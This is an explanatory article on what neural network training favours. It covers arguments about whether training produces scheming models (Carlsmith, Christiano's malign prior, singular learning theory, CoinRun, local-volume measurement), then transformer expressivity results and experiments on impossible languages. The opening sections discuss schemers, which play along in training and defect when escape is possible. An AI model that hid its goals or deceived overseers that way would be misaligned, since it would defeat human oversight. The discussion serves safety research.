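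The same rate would apply to the extra reasoning that a schemer needs. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, partly because the reasoning takes time as well as weights. Developers might be able to increase the disadvantage by giving a model less time or making it reason in text that people can read.

A very strong preference for simple goals would also mean that, if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, we should expect a schemer that wanted hydrogen even if its training was entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this. Goals that come up often in training may be simpler for a model to adopt, but the intended goal would share that advantage. A model that expected training to keep simplifying its goal would have less reason to scheme to protect that goal.

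Belrose and Pope also parody this argument. In their version, a network that memorises the training data could give the same answer to every other input, which is simpler than generalising, so a preference for simplicity should favour memorising. This parody is weaker because, as Carlsmith replied, fitting the training data and then switching to something quite different does not seem simple, since the network has to store the training answers and recognise when to stop using them.

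They also offer some evidence that the biases of real networks work against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Deep networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would have difficulty carrying out long chains of reasoning. Both points are plausible but indirect. A clue that looks subtle to a person might make a large difference to a model's internal state, and a model that reasons in writing before it answers does not have to complete the whole chain in one pass through the network.

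### The malign-prior argument

Paul Christiano developed a more speculative argument about Solomonoff's prior itself, which favours short programs however long they take to run. One fairly short program might simulate a universe with simple laws of physics. If it ran long enough, intelligent beings could evolve there and work out that someone was using such a prior to make predictions, with their own universe as one of the programs. They could make their universe output correct predictions until the user relied on them, then change an important prediction for their own benefit.

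Predicting the same data honestly might take a longer program, because the program would have to describe the data directly, while the simulation would need only the laws of physics and instructions for reading off the output. If the simulation were shorter, the prior would give more weight to the beings' predictions than to honest ones, and a preference for short programs would therefore favour a schemer.

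The argument does not transfer easily to neural networks. Carlsmith doubts that it should get much weight, if any, and Belrose and Pope point out that no real computer can carry out Solomonoff's method. A network also does a fixed amount of calculation for each output, far too little to simulate a universe with life in it, so a limit on what the network can represent rules out the unwanted solution.

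### When a simpler solution beats the right one

In the cases discussed so far, the unwanted solution fits the training data as well as the intended one. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes how training could settle on a simpler solution even when it fits the data slightly worse.

They use *singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed to study models in which many settings of the weights do the same thing. In Bayesian learning, the data gradually shift probability from some settings of the weights to others. For the region around a particular solution, we can think of the theory as giving a cost:

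cost ≈ nL + λ ln n

Here *n* is the number of training examples and *L* is the solution's average error on them. The solution's complexity, λ, is low if many nearby settings of the weights work almost as well. The region with the lowest value of the formula gets the most probability. In effect, the formula counts settings of the weights, but those that fit the data badly count for less.

Suppose a shortcut's average error is 0.01 higher than the intended solution's, but its λ is 10 lower. The extra error counts 0.01*n* against the shortcut, and its simplicity counts 10 ln *n* in its favour.

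| Training examples | Cost of the extra errors | Saving from simplicity | Favoured solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 69 | The shortcut |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92 | The intended solution |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 115 | The intended solution |

The switch comes at about 9,100 examples, but it would take about 117,000 if the difference in error were only 0.001. A shortcut that fails only in rare cases can therefore last a long time. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about this because a full description of good behaviour might run to thousands of pages of rules and exceptions, while a model could follow a much simpler rule that agrees with them nearly all the time. They add that compressing a finished model to run on a phone could make the problem worse, because compression usually gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

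The theory describes Bayesian learning, which differs from ordinary training. As evidence that something similar happens in practice, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. The networks first moved towards a simpler solution that generalised, and later towards a more complex one that memorised and fitted better. The same mechanism can favour a good solution or a bad one, depending on which is simpler.

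Enough data will eventually favour the intended solution over the shortcut, because the shortcut makes mistakes in training. More data would not remedy scheming in the same way, because a successful schemer makes no mistakes in training.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a well-known example of an unwanted goal. An agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still ran to the right and often ignored the coin. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent kept its skill at the game but used it for the wrong goal.

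"Reach the coin" and "run to the right" both fitted the training levels perfectly, as did a vast number of absurd rules. The agent learned to run to the right, a rule that people find easy to understand. This is hard to explain if training picks at random from all the rules that fit, but we might expect it if training favours simple rules and running right was simpler than looking for a coin.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post pointed out that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training levels fixed the problem. Astronomically many rules would still have fit those levels and failed elsewhere, but the agent learned to go to the coin. A little data that separated the two simplest rules was enough.

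The CoinRun agent was not scheming, because it did not know it was in training. It lost reward as soon as the coin moved, so training could correct its mistake. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring, because until a model understands its situation, training will penalise any long-term goal that leads it to give up reward, and developers can deliberately look for such cases. Once a model understands its situation, moving the coin may only teach it to collect the coin during training.

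### Measuring what training favours

Researchers have begun to measure how common different kinds of solution are among settings of a network's weights. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the probability that randomly chosen weights would fall in the region around a trained network where networks behave similarly. They call this the network's *local volume*. An earlier method often gave only a lower limit, which they improved by using information that common training methods already record about how sensitive the network is to each weight. Networks that memorised their training data had a smaller local volume than networks that generalised, so for this question, at least, counting weight settings gives the right answer, whereas counting functions does not.

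Local volume predicts the result of training only if training resembles a random choice among the weights that fit the data. Chiang and colleagues' experiment with randomly chosen weights suggested that it does, but other researchers found that networks chosen this way generalised poorly. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that such conflicts arose because the experiments used training sets of different sizes. The researchers tested sizes in between, using networks whose weights could take only two values. Ordinary training generalised better than random choice with little data, but its advantage shrank as the data grew. A count of weights may therefore be a better guide when there is plenty of data, since with less data the training method has a bias of its own.

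These two experiments are about memorising and generalising, and neither measures how much of weight space schemers occupy. EleutherAI, a research group that released software for measuring local volume, thought such measurements might help detect schemers, because small changes to the weights might disrupt a strategising model's behaviour more than other models' behaviour. But even a reliable detector would not measure how often training produces schemers.

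When goals show in behaviour, researchers can measure the bias directly. They can train many networks on data that fit two goals equally well, then test them where the goals call for different behaviour and count how many networks pursue each. CoinRun and the zebra questions are small experiments of this kind. For a schemer, researchers would need a test that the model did not recognise as a test, or a way to identify its goal from its internal workings. Without such measurements, we can know that a network can represent both the intended goal and a schemer's goal but not know which one training will produce.

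## Whether transformers learn what they can represent

For functions simpler than a large model's goals, researchers can prove what a network can represent, then train networks and see what they learn. Most of this work is about transformers that answer in a single pass, without writing intermediate text. Nobody can yet list the goals a large model could represent and check which of them training reaches.

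A transformer turns each symbol of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from other positions by *attention*, a weighted average whose weights depend on what the positions contain. Each position then does a small calculation of its own. A longer input adds positions but not layers, so the network cannot carry out a longer chain of steps.

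### Circuits and counting programs

Researchers usually measure this power by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the natural comparison is with constant-depth circuits, in which the longest path from input to output stays the same length however many bits the input has. The number of gates in these circuits grows no faster than some power of the input length.

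The class *AC⁰* contains everything such circuits can compute with AND, OR and NOT gates. The class *TC⁰* also allows counting gates, which output 1 if at least a chosen number of their inputs are 1.

Two functions show the difference. *Parity* is true when the number of ones in a string of bits is odd, and *majority* is true when there are more ones than zeros. Neither is in AC⁰. The obvious circuit for parity has a gate for every string with an odd number of ones, which means 128 gates for eight bits but about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 bits. A circuit with counting gates can compute parity easily by checking whether there is at least one 1 but not two, or at least three but not four, and so on.

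Which circuit complexity class transformers fall into depends on how we idealise them, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. With *hard* attention, each position copies from only one other position, and the network can compute only functions in AC⁰. Real transformers use *soft* attention, which averages over many positions. They can compute only functions in TC⁰ if the precision of their numbers grows slowly with input length, and only functions in AC⁰ if the precision is fixed.

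Transformers with hard attention limited to earlier positions recognise a smaller class, the *star-free* languages. These are the regular languages that do not require counting in cycles. A star-free rule can require an "a" somewhere before a "b", but not an even number of a's.

AC⁰ and TC⁰ are upper bounds on what transformers can compute, so a transformer may still be unable to compute a function inside them. *C-RASP*, a small programming language, gives a lower bound because every program in it can be converted into a transformer. Its main operation counts how many positions so far meet some condition, and a program can add these counts and compare them.

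A C-RASP program for majority counts the ones and the zeros and compares the totals. To check that brackets balance, a program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and marks the position as bad if there are more closing ones. It accepts the string if no position is bad and the final counts are equal. A transformer can do this counting by giving all earlier positions equal weight, so that the average is the share of positions that meet a given condition. C-RASP has no program for parity, and it cannot direct attention to a position based on that position's content.

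### Flipping one bit

Parity and majority also differ in how much they depend on single bits. The *sensitivity* of a string is the number of its bits that would change the answer if we flipped them one at a time. For five bits, the numbers are:

| Ones in the string | Number of strings | Flips that change parity | Flips that change majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
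| 2 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Flipping any bit adds or removes a 1, so it always changes parity. It can change the majority only when the string has two or three ones. In a string with two ones, for example, flipping any of the three zeros creates a majority of ones. The average sensitivity of majority is therefore 60/32, or about 1.9, compared with 5 for parity.

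The gap widens with length, because the average number of single-bit flips that change the output equals the length for parity but grows only with its square root for majority. For 101 bits, the averages are 101 and about 8, and in about 84 per cent of strings no single flip changes the majority.

### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares the predictions of seven theories with the behaviour of trained networks. Four of the theories predict that a task is easy if it is star-free, is in AC⁰, is in TC⁰ or has a C-RASP program, respectively.

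Two others measure communication. Massively parallel computation (MPC) treats the positions as machines with limited memory that exchange messages, and a task is easy if they can solve it in a constant number of rounds. The bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) cuts the input in two and measures how much information about the first part must reach the second. A task is easy if a fixed-size summary of the first part, plus a fixed number of its symbols selected according to the second part, is always enough. Parity is easy by this measure because one bit summarises the first part. Majority is hard because the summary has to contain a count, which needs more bits as the input grows.

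The seventh theory, Sensitivity, is the only one about learning. Under this theory, a yes/no function is hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length. The theory does not apply to some of the tasks.

The tasks included parity, majority, addition, balanced brackets, looking up the symbol at a given position, and deciding whether two points in a network of links are connected. In *one-hop induction*, the answer is the symbol that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol. In "c a d b a", the last symbol is "a" and the earlier "a" was followed by "d", so the answer is "d". Two-hop induction repeats the step from that "d".

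Altabaa and colleagues measured success in three ways:

- **Familiar lengths.** They trained a four-layer transformer on inputs of one length, from 8 to 256, with between 256 and 65,536 examples, and tested it on new examples of the same length.
- **Longer inputs.** They trained transformers on lengths from 8 to 32 and tested them on lengths up to 256. This is a test of *length generalisation*, or success on inputs longer than any seen in training. They tried 27 configurations, combining three sizes of network with nine *positional encodings*, which are ways of telling the network where each symbol is.
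- **Pretrained models.** They gave five language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, a description of each task and three solved examples. The models had to answer inputs of up to 128 items without intermediate reasoning.

A network counted as solving a task if it scored at least 90 per cent at the longest length, on a scale where the best constant answer usually scores zero. For longer inputs, a single trained network had to reach this score at every length. One success among the five random seeds was enough, so the criterion was generous.

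| Theory | Parity | Majority | One-hop induction | Right at familiar lengths | Right on longer inputs | Right for pretrained models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star-free | hard | hard | easy | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | hard | hard | easy | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | easy | easy | easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | hard | easy | hard | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
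| MPC | easy | easy | easy | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | easy | hard | easy | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | hard | easy | no prediction | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

Predictions of difficulty were more reliable than predictions of ease. At familiar lengths, 34 of the 40 predictions that a task would be hard were right, compared with only 47 of the 83 predictions that a task would be easy. A prediction of ease usually means that someone has hand-designed a transformer that does the task, or that no proof rules one out, and neither implies that training will find such a transformer.

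These scores are weak evidence for any particular theory, though, and the individual tasks are more informative. Calling every task hard would have been right for 11 of the 19 tasks at familiar lengths, 10 of 16 on longer inputs and 15 of 17 for the pretrained models. That beats TC⁰ and MPC on all three measures, and every theory on the pretrained models.

### Failures and successes

The small transformers failed to fit their training data on parity. With eight-bit inputs and 65,536 examples, training accuracy ranged from 49.7 to 59.1 per cent across the five seeds. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so each appeared about 2,000 times during training, and the network could in principle have memorised the answers.

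A lack of data does not explain the failure either. A learner that considered only the parities of subsets of the eight bits would have 256 rules to choose from. By the bound for finite classes, 171 examples would be enough for at most 5 per cent error with 95 per cent confidence. The star-free, AC⁰ and C-RASP results correctly predicted that parity would be hard, but they did so on the grounds that transformers cannot compute it at every length, which does not explain a failure on eight bits.

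The networks learned majority and generalised to longer inputs, which contradicts the predictions from star-free languages, AC⁰ and BAPO. All three predictions are based on hard attention, so they leave out attention's ability to average over the whole input.

C-RASP has the opposite weakness: it can average but cannot look things up by content. It wrongly predicted that one-hop induction would be hard. The networks learned the task at every length, and 5 of the 27 configurations generalised to inputs of 256 symbols. Altabaa and colleagues also proved that, for a family of lookup tasks, C-RASP programs must grow exponentially with the size of the lookup key, while a single attention head only has to grow in proportion to it. The networks solved two-hop induction only at length 8 and never solved three-hop induction. C-RASP had predicted these failures, but only because it cannot look things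 up by content, which is also why it was wrong about one hop.

How a transformer is trained also matters. One task lists the links in a graph and then asks whether a particular link is among them. Small transformers failed at this when they received feedback only on the final answer. When the question came first and they received feedback on every link, they solved the task at every length except 128, where the best seed reached 87 per cent. We cannot tell how much each change contributed, but the transformers could evidently represent the solution.

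Positional encodings had a similar effect on longer inputs. Relative encodings worked for one-hop induction. On balanced brackets of unlimited depth, only one of 135 trained networks generalised, and it had no positional encoding.

The pretrained models failed at parity too. As inputs grew, they also failed at majority and at looking up a symbol by position, both of which the small transformers had learned. But they reliably found links, which the small transformers had not managed without extra feedback. All five models had newer successors by the time the study appeared, so the scores may be out of date. Still, the contrast suggests that a proof about the transformer design is a poor guide to what a particular language model can do, which also depends on its training text and on how it divides text into symbols.

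### Why training rarely finds parity

The theory that Altabaa and colleagues call Sensitivity comes from Hahn and Rofin's *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024). Their explanation starts from the fact that attention averages over its input. Flipping one of *n* input bits changes such an average by only about 1/*n*, but when the task is parity, it must reverse the answer.

Transformers can overcome this with *layer normalisation*, which rescales the numbers at each position to a standard spread. If those numbers are nearly equal, rescaling magnifies their differences. David Chiang and Peter Cholak used this in 2022 to design a transformer that computes parity, but they could not train a transformer to find such a solution.

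Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer needs ever larger weights or ever more magnification to compute parity on longer inputs. If the weights stay a fixed size, the average square of the magnification must grow at least about as fast as √*n*/log *n*, where *n* is the input length. Extreme magnification makes a network fragile, because a slight change in its weights alters the tiny differences it magnifies.

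They measured this fragility as *sharpness*, the average squared change in the output when every weight moves slightly in a random direction. If the two answers are −1 and 1, the sharpness of a network that computes parity approaches 1 or more as inputs get longer, however small the movement, provided the network is wide enough for its depth. A network that always output 0 would have an average squared error of 1. The weight settings that compute parity are therefore isolated, so training, which adjusts weights in small steps, is unlikely to find them.

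Their experiments fit this account. They trained transformers on lengths from 4 to 30 and measured the sharpness of those that succeeded. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length, while for majority it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In the 39 successful runs on parity with 25 bits, the error fell suddenly to zero when sharpness jumped. These successes on much longer strings also show that the failure on eight bits depended partly on the training set-up.

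The same bias affects how transformers fill in missing data. Hahn and Rofin chose random yes/no functions of ten bits and trained transformers on the answers for 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. On the remaining strings, the transformers' answers were less sensitive than the true function. This resembles the bias towards compressible functions that Mingard and colleagues found in simpler networks. Sensitivity and compressibility are different, though, since parity is very easy to describe but as sensitive as a function can be.

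The proofs apply only in the limit of infinitely long inputs and only to transformers in which every position can attend to the whole input. They describe the shape of the error surface, not the path that training takes across it. Low sensitivity also does not guarantee that a network will learn a task. In all three of the theory's wrong predictions at familiar lengths, the networks did not learn a task that was predicted to be easy. One of these tasks was to look up two or three bits and compute their parity.

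In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) go beyond average sensitivity and count the strings with zero sensitivity. They prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly computes a function with many such strings once inputs are long enough. Majority has very many, but parity has none, so the weights that compute parity at every length have zero volume in the space of possible weights.

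Transformers easily learn to report the first bit of a string, although the same reasoning implies that they can't, since flipping that bit always changes the answer. The conflict probably arises because the theorem applies only to inputs that are "long enough". For a network with four layers and a width of 256, the theorem requires more zero-sensitivity strings than there are strings in total until inputs reach about 200 bits, so it cannot rule anything out below that length.

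### Twelve languages and an exact theory

In one set of experiments, transformers learned exactly what they could represent in theory. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, considered transformers with soft attention, fixed precision and no positional encoding, in which each position attends only to earlier ones. They proved that these transformers recognise exactly the languages definable in a simple logic. Its formulas can specify which symbol is at a position, combine statements with "and" and "not", and express that something was true at some earlier position.

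An equivalent description uses finite-state machines that never return to a state once they have left it. A machine that checks whether a string starts with "a" stays in the same state after reading the first symbol. A machine for parity has to switch between "odd" and "even" at every 1, so parity is outside the class. Checking whether a string ends with "a" is also outside it, because the machine has to keep switching between "yes" and "no" as new symbols arrive.

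Li and Cotterell trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols from twelve languages and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. For each of the five languages inside the class, at least one of 15 runs was perfect, but no run was perfect on any of the seven outside it. The best run scored 52.1 per cent on parity and 64.8 per cent on the last symbol. LSTMs, one of the designs in the zebra experiment, were perfect in at least one run on every language, so the training data were sufficient to learn all twelve.

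This is a more impressive match than any of the seven theories achieved, but there are reasons for caution. The theory excludes majority, which Altabaa and colleagues' transformers learned and extended to 256 bits, although they used other positional encodings and needed only 90 per cent. The proof also relies on limited precision, but Li and Cotterell note that, at the lengths tested, their networks' numbers were precise enough for attention to cover the whole string evenly. The failures may therefore be due as much to what training favours as to what the network can represent. Finally, five languages are a small sample of the class, and the networks averaged only 88.8 per cent across runs on one of them.

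### From programs to numbers of examples

Two papers from 2026 try to turn proofs about what transformers can represent into estimates of how much data they need. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2026) starts from a C-RASP program and the small transformer that carries it out. A larger transformer contains this small one if certain weights have the right values and the rest do not interfere.

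If *M* weights have to take particular values and each weight has *Q* possible values, the chance that random weights meet these conditions is Q^(−M). This chance plays the role of P(h) in the bound for weighted rules, so the number of examples needed is roughly *M* ln *Q* divided by the error we allow. For a given program, *M* grows in proportion to the number of layers times the width of the network, so doubling the width doubles the bound. A bound that counts every weight would quadruple, because it grows with the square of the width.

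The result applies to balanced brackets, which have a short program, but not to parity, which has none. It also assumes a learner that draws weights at random until they fit the data, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiment. This could take an enormous number of attempts, so the bound limits the data needed but not the time. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not test the bound on trained networks.

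In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) start from sharpness instead. Any function of a string of bits is a weighted sum of parities over different subsets of the bits. They design a transformer by hand for functions that need only a few parities, and show that its sharpness grows at most in proportion to the number of parities times the cube of the number of bits in each. If training finds a solution that is no sharper than this one and has no larger weights, a guarantee on new examples applies to that solution too. In their experiments, the trained solutions were about a hundred times better than the hand-designed one in both sharpness and weight size.

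Their example is a sum of ten two-bit parities on strings of 20 bits. When they estimated one term of the bound by experiment, the bound became informative at 8,192 examples, less than 1 per cent of the million or so possible strings. The fully proved version needs about two billion examples, far more than there are strings.

### What the barrier lets through

These results show that transformers do not easily learn everything they can represent. Parity is the clearest example, because a transformer can represent it and the data are enough to determine it, yet training usually fails to find it. How easily a network learns a function also depends on the feedback, the positional encoding and the length of the inputs, so a list of representable functions cannot show which ones it will learn easily.

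High sensitivity makes a function hard for transformers to learn, but this does little to stop them learning absurd rules, because a rule's sensitivity has little to do with whether people find it natural. Heinz's unattested rule, that the first and last sounds of a word must agree, depends on only two positions, however long the word is. For words made only of "s" and "ʃ", its average sensitivity is 2, so Hahn and Rofin's theory gives no reason to expect transformers to have difficulty learning it. Hahn and Rofin consider only functions with a single output, but extending their theory to Pinker and Prince's two rules, copying a word and reversing it, would not distinguish them, because in both rules each output letter depends on exactly one input letter.

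## Whether language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones

In 2023 Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in *The New York Times* that large language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They meant that a model learns English no more easily than it learns a language that is impossible for humans. Andrea Moro, Johan Bolhuis and their colleagues made a similar claim. If they are right, a model's success with English is weak evidence about how people learn languages, because the model would have succeeded with almost anything.

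According to Moro and colleagues, the rules of an impossible language depend on the linear order of words, whereas the rules of human languages refer to phrases.

Asking whether a model learns such a language "as easily" as English could mean asking whether it ever comes to follow the rule, how much training it needs to do so, or which rule it would follow if its training data fitted both a natural rule and an unnatural one, as in the zebra experiment. These questions can have different answers. For example, most people can learn to recite the alphabet backwards, but it takes extra practice, and nobody who had heard only "A" would guess that "Z" comes next.

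### The experiment behind the claim

*Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) points out that the critics cited only one experiment, from *Priorless Recurrent Networks Learn Curiously* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2020). Mitchell and Bowers trained LSTMs, one of the older designs in the zebra experiment, on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. They altered the text in three ways, each time putting a marker at a random point in the sentence and changing what came after it. In the examples below, the marker is a diamond.

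| Version | Example | Correct verb form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | The man whose dog barks likes apples | 79.3% |
| Rest of the sentence reversed | The man whose dog ◇ apples likes barks | 79.3% |
| One word repeated 23 times | The dog ◇ bark bark … bark barks | 73.2% |
| Every later word replaced by another, using a fixed random list | The man whose dog ◇ and copy Simpson | 75.6% |

The last column shows how often the network gave a higher score to the verb form that agreed with the subject when the marker came between the subject and the verb. The repeated word was the hardest case to get right by luck, because Mitchell and Bowers repeated the wrong form of the verb, and a network that lost count would tend to predict that form again.

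None of the differences was statistically significant, and Mitchell and Bowers concluded that these networks have no bias towards the kind of grammar found in human languages. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The score for the repeated word was six points below the original, with an uncertainty of about five points in that difference, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size. It also measured only the final accuracy on one point of grammar, after 40 passes through the data, so it shows that LSTMs can learn to handle unnatural sentences but not that they learn them as quickly as English.

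### GPT-2 and altered English

Kallini and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-2 small, an early transformer language model. For each language, they made an altered copy of a text of about 100 million words, roughly the amount of language available to a child. They then trained the model from scratch on each copy five times, with different random seeds.

GPT-2 reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", and most of the alterations move these tokens around. The sentence "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes:

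| Language | The sentence |
| --- | --- |
| English | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Random shuffle: a new order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle: one order for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle: one order for every group of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Even–odd: every second token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
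| Partial reversal after a marker, R | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Full reversal | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Token hop: a verb marker, S, four tokens after the verb | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| Word hop: the marker four words after the verb | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

In the hop languages, the marker S replaces the ending of a singular verb, and plural verbs have the marker P. Each family of languages has its own control. The control for the reversal languages is English with the marker R added and nothing reversed. The control for the hop languages is English with the verb marker directly after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf."

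The main metric was *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The random shuffle had the highest perplexity for most of training, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones. English had the lowest. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the researchers called the differences for the hop languages "quite minimal".

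Kallini and colleagues published these results as curves. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, later trained GPT-2 on nearly the same set of languages and gave figures:

| Language | Perplexity | Perplexity of the control | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random shuffle | 42.73 | 23.24 | 84% |
| Fixed shuffle | 36.79 | 23.24 | 58% |
| Even–odd | 30.28 | 23.24 | 30% |
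| Word hop | 32.14 | 24.26 | 32% |
| Token hop | 26.22 | 24.26 | 8% |
| Partial reversal | 23.08 | 21.00 | 10% |
| Full reversal | 21.24 | 21.00 | 1% |

The two studies' results match for the shuffles but differ for the smaller gaps. Jia and colleagues found a substantial gap for word hop. They also found partial reversal harder than full reversal, whereas Kallini and colleagues had found it slightly easier.

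Perplexity averages over every token, so it can obscure how well a model predicts the one token that matters for a rule. For the hop languages, Kallini and colleagues therefore measured the *surprisal* of the verb marker alone. Surprisal is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives a token, so a probability of 1/2 is 1 bit and a probability of 1/64 is 6 bits. The marker had the lowest surprisal in the control language, where it comes directly after the verb. They then deleted the marker and measured the surprisal of the next token. A model that has learned the rule should assign that token a much higher surprisal than the marker, and this difference was also largest for the control. Token hop came second and word hop last, perhaps because GPT-2 processes tokens and has to learn where words begin and end.

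The models did learn the counting rules, though. To find out how, the researchers ran a model on two beginnings of a sentence that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They copied the model's internal state at one position and one layer from the plural run into the singular run, then checked whether the model now expected the plural marker. In the lower layers, it did when they copied the state at the subject. From about the third of the network's 12 layers, it did when they copied the state at the last position before the marker was due. So the network stores whether the subject is singular or plural at the subject, then moves that information to the place where the marker belongs.

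All three kinds of model did this, whether the marker came directly after the verb or four places later. The control reached nearly 100 per cent on this test sooner, after about 1,500 of the 3,000 training steps. GPT-2 can therefore learn to count to four, and can use much the same mechanisms for this as for a natural rule, but it takes longer to learn to count.

### Information locality

Anyone who knew the rule could turn a sentence in any of these languages back into English, except for the random shuffle. A perfect predictor would therefore have the same perplexity on each reversible language as on its control, because it could give each altered sentence the probability of the original English one. Any gap on the reversible languages comes from the learner rather than the data.

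Kallini and colleagues think the relevant bias is towards *information locality*, the tendency for words that help to predict each other to stand close together. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) gives the example of "big brown box", which English speakers say instead of "brown big box". This order keeps "brown" next to "box", and the two words predict each other well because many boxes are brown. Futrell and Mahowald trace the bias in models to their training task, predicting the next token from the ones before it. People also process speech as it arrives, so they may have a similar bias for a similar reason.

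This account fits the order of the results fairly well. Local shuffles over a larger window move neighbours further apart, and they had higher perplexity. Even–odd has a very simple rule but separates every pair of neighbouring tokens, and its gap was 30 per cent in the later study. Full reversal keeps every pair of words the same distance apart, and its gap was tiny.

A preference for locality therefore does not discourage reversal, the rule that Pinker and Prince used against the verb model. Nor does it prevent a GPT-2 model from learning text that violates it, though the model does so with more difficulty.

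### From English to other languages

All of this evidence came from English. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) extended it to 12 languages from four families in *Anything Goes?*. The title comes from an email in which Chomsky compared language models to a theory of physics that consists of the words "Anything goes". They used translations of the same sentences, about ten million words in the English version, and trained GPT-2 small three times on each language and on nine altered versions of it, including shuffles and full reversal.

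For 11 of the 12 languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than every altered version at every point measured. The exception was Italian, where swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens gave a slightly, but not significantly, lower perplexity. In several languages, including French and Portuguese, some of the gaps became small or insignificant as training went on. This is good evidence that the models learned the real languages sooner, though they partly caught up on some of the altered ones.

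Yang and colleagues also found that some real languages were harder for language models than some impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three. A simple classifier separating real from impossible languages by their perplexities scored 0.75, where 1 would be perfect. But a good model of human learning may not need to pass this test. Russian text may be harder to predict than English for reasons unrelated to whether people can learn it, such as how much information a token carries, and shuffling English does not remove those differences.

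Yang and colleagues' last experiment used languages much closer to real ones. Some orders of determiner, number, adjective and noun seem never to occur as the normal order in any language. One of them, in English, would give "She enjoyed books three the fantastically interesting a lot." They rewrote English, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese so that noun phrases always followed one fixed order, and tried two unattested orders and three attested ones.

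All five had lower perplexity than the original languages, although the difference was significant only for English. This is probably because real languages are not perfectly regular. English normally puts numbers before adjectives, but people also say "a beautiful five days". Imposing any single order removes such exceptions and makes the text more predictable. Even English with its own usual order imposed everywhere had lower perplexity than ordinary English. Perplexity is therefore a misleading measure of naturalness when one language is more regular than another.

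A more direct test gave a different result, suggesting a modest bias towards attested orders. The researchers took pairs of sentences that differed only in word order inside noun phrases, and counted how often a model gave the higher probability to the order it had been trained on. For both unattested orders, and in all four languages, models trained on the real language did this more often than models trained on the altered one. The results for attested orders were less clear, because in English and Chinese the models trained on real text also did better than those trained on orders that other languages use.

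### Nine languages with no clear gap

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a very different result from a similar experiment. They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of nine languages: Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They compared each language with six altered versions, which made 54 pairs.

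The real language had the lower average perplexity during training in only 28 of the 54 pairs, about what we would expect from tossing a coin. In most cases the two learning curves almost coincided. The results varied with the alteration:

| Alteration | Languages in which the real version was easier |
| --- | --- |
| Swapping neighbouring tokens | 8 of 9 |
| Full reversal | 2 of 9 |
| Swapping the first and third tokens of the sentence | 2 of 9 |
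| The other three combined (fixed shuffle, partial reversal, marker three tokens after the verb) | 16 of 27 |

Differences between languages were also much larger than differences between a language and its altered versions. Russian and Italian, for instance, were harder than every altered version of the other languages. Ziv and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 does not systematically separate possible from impossible languages.

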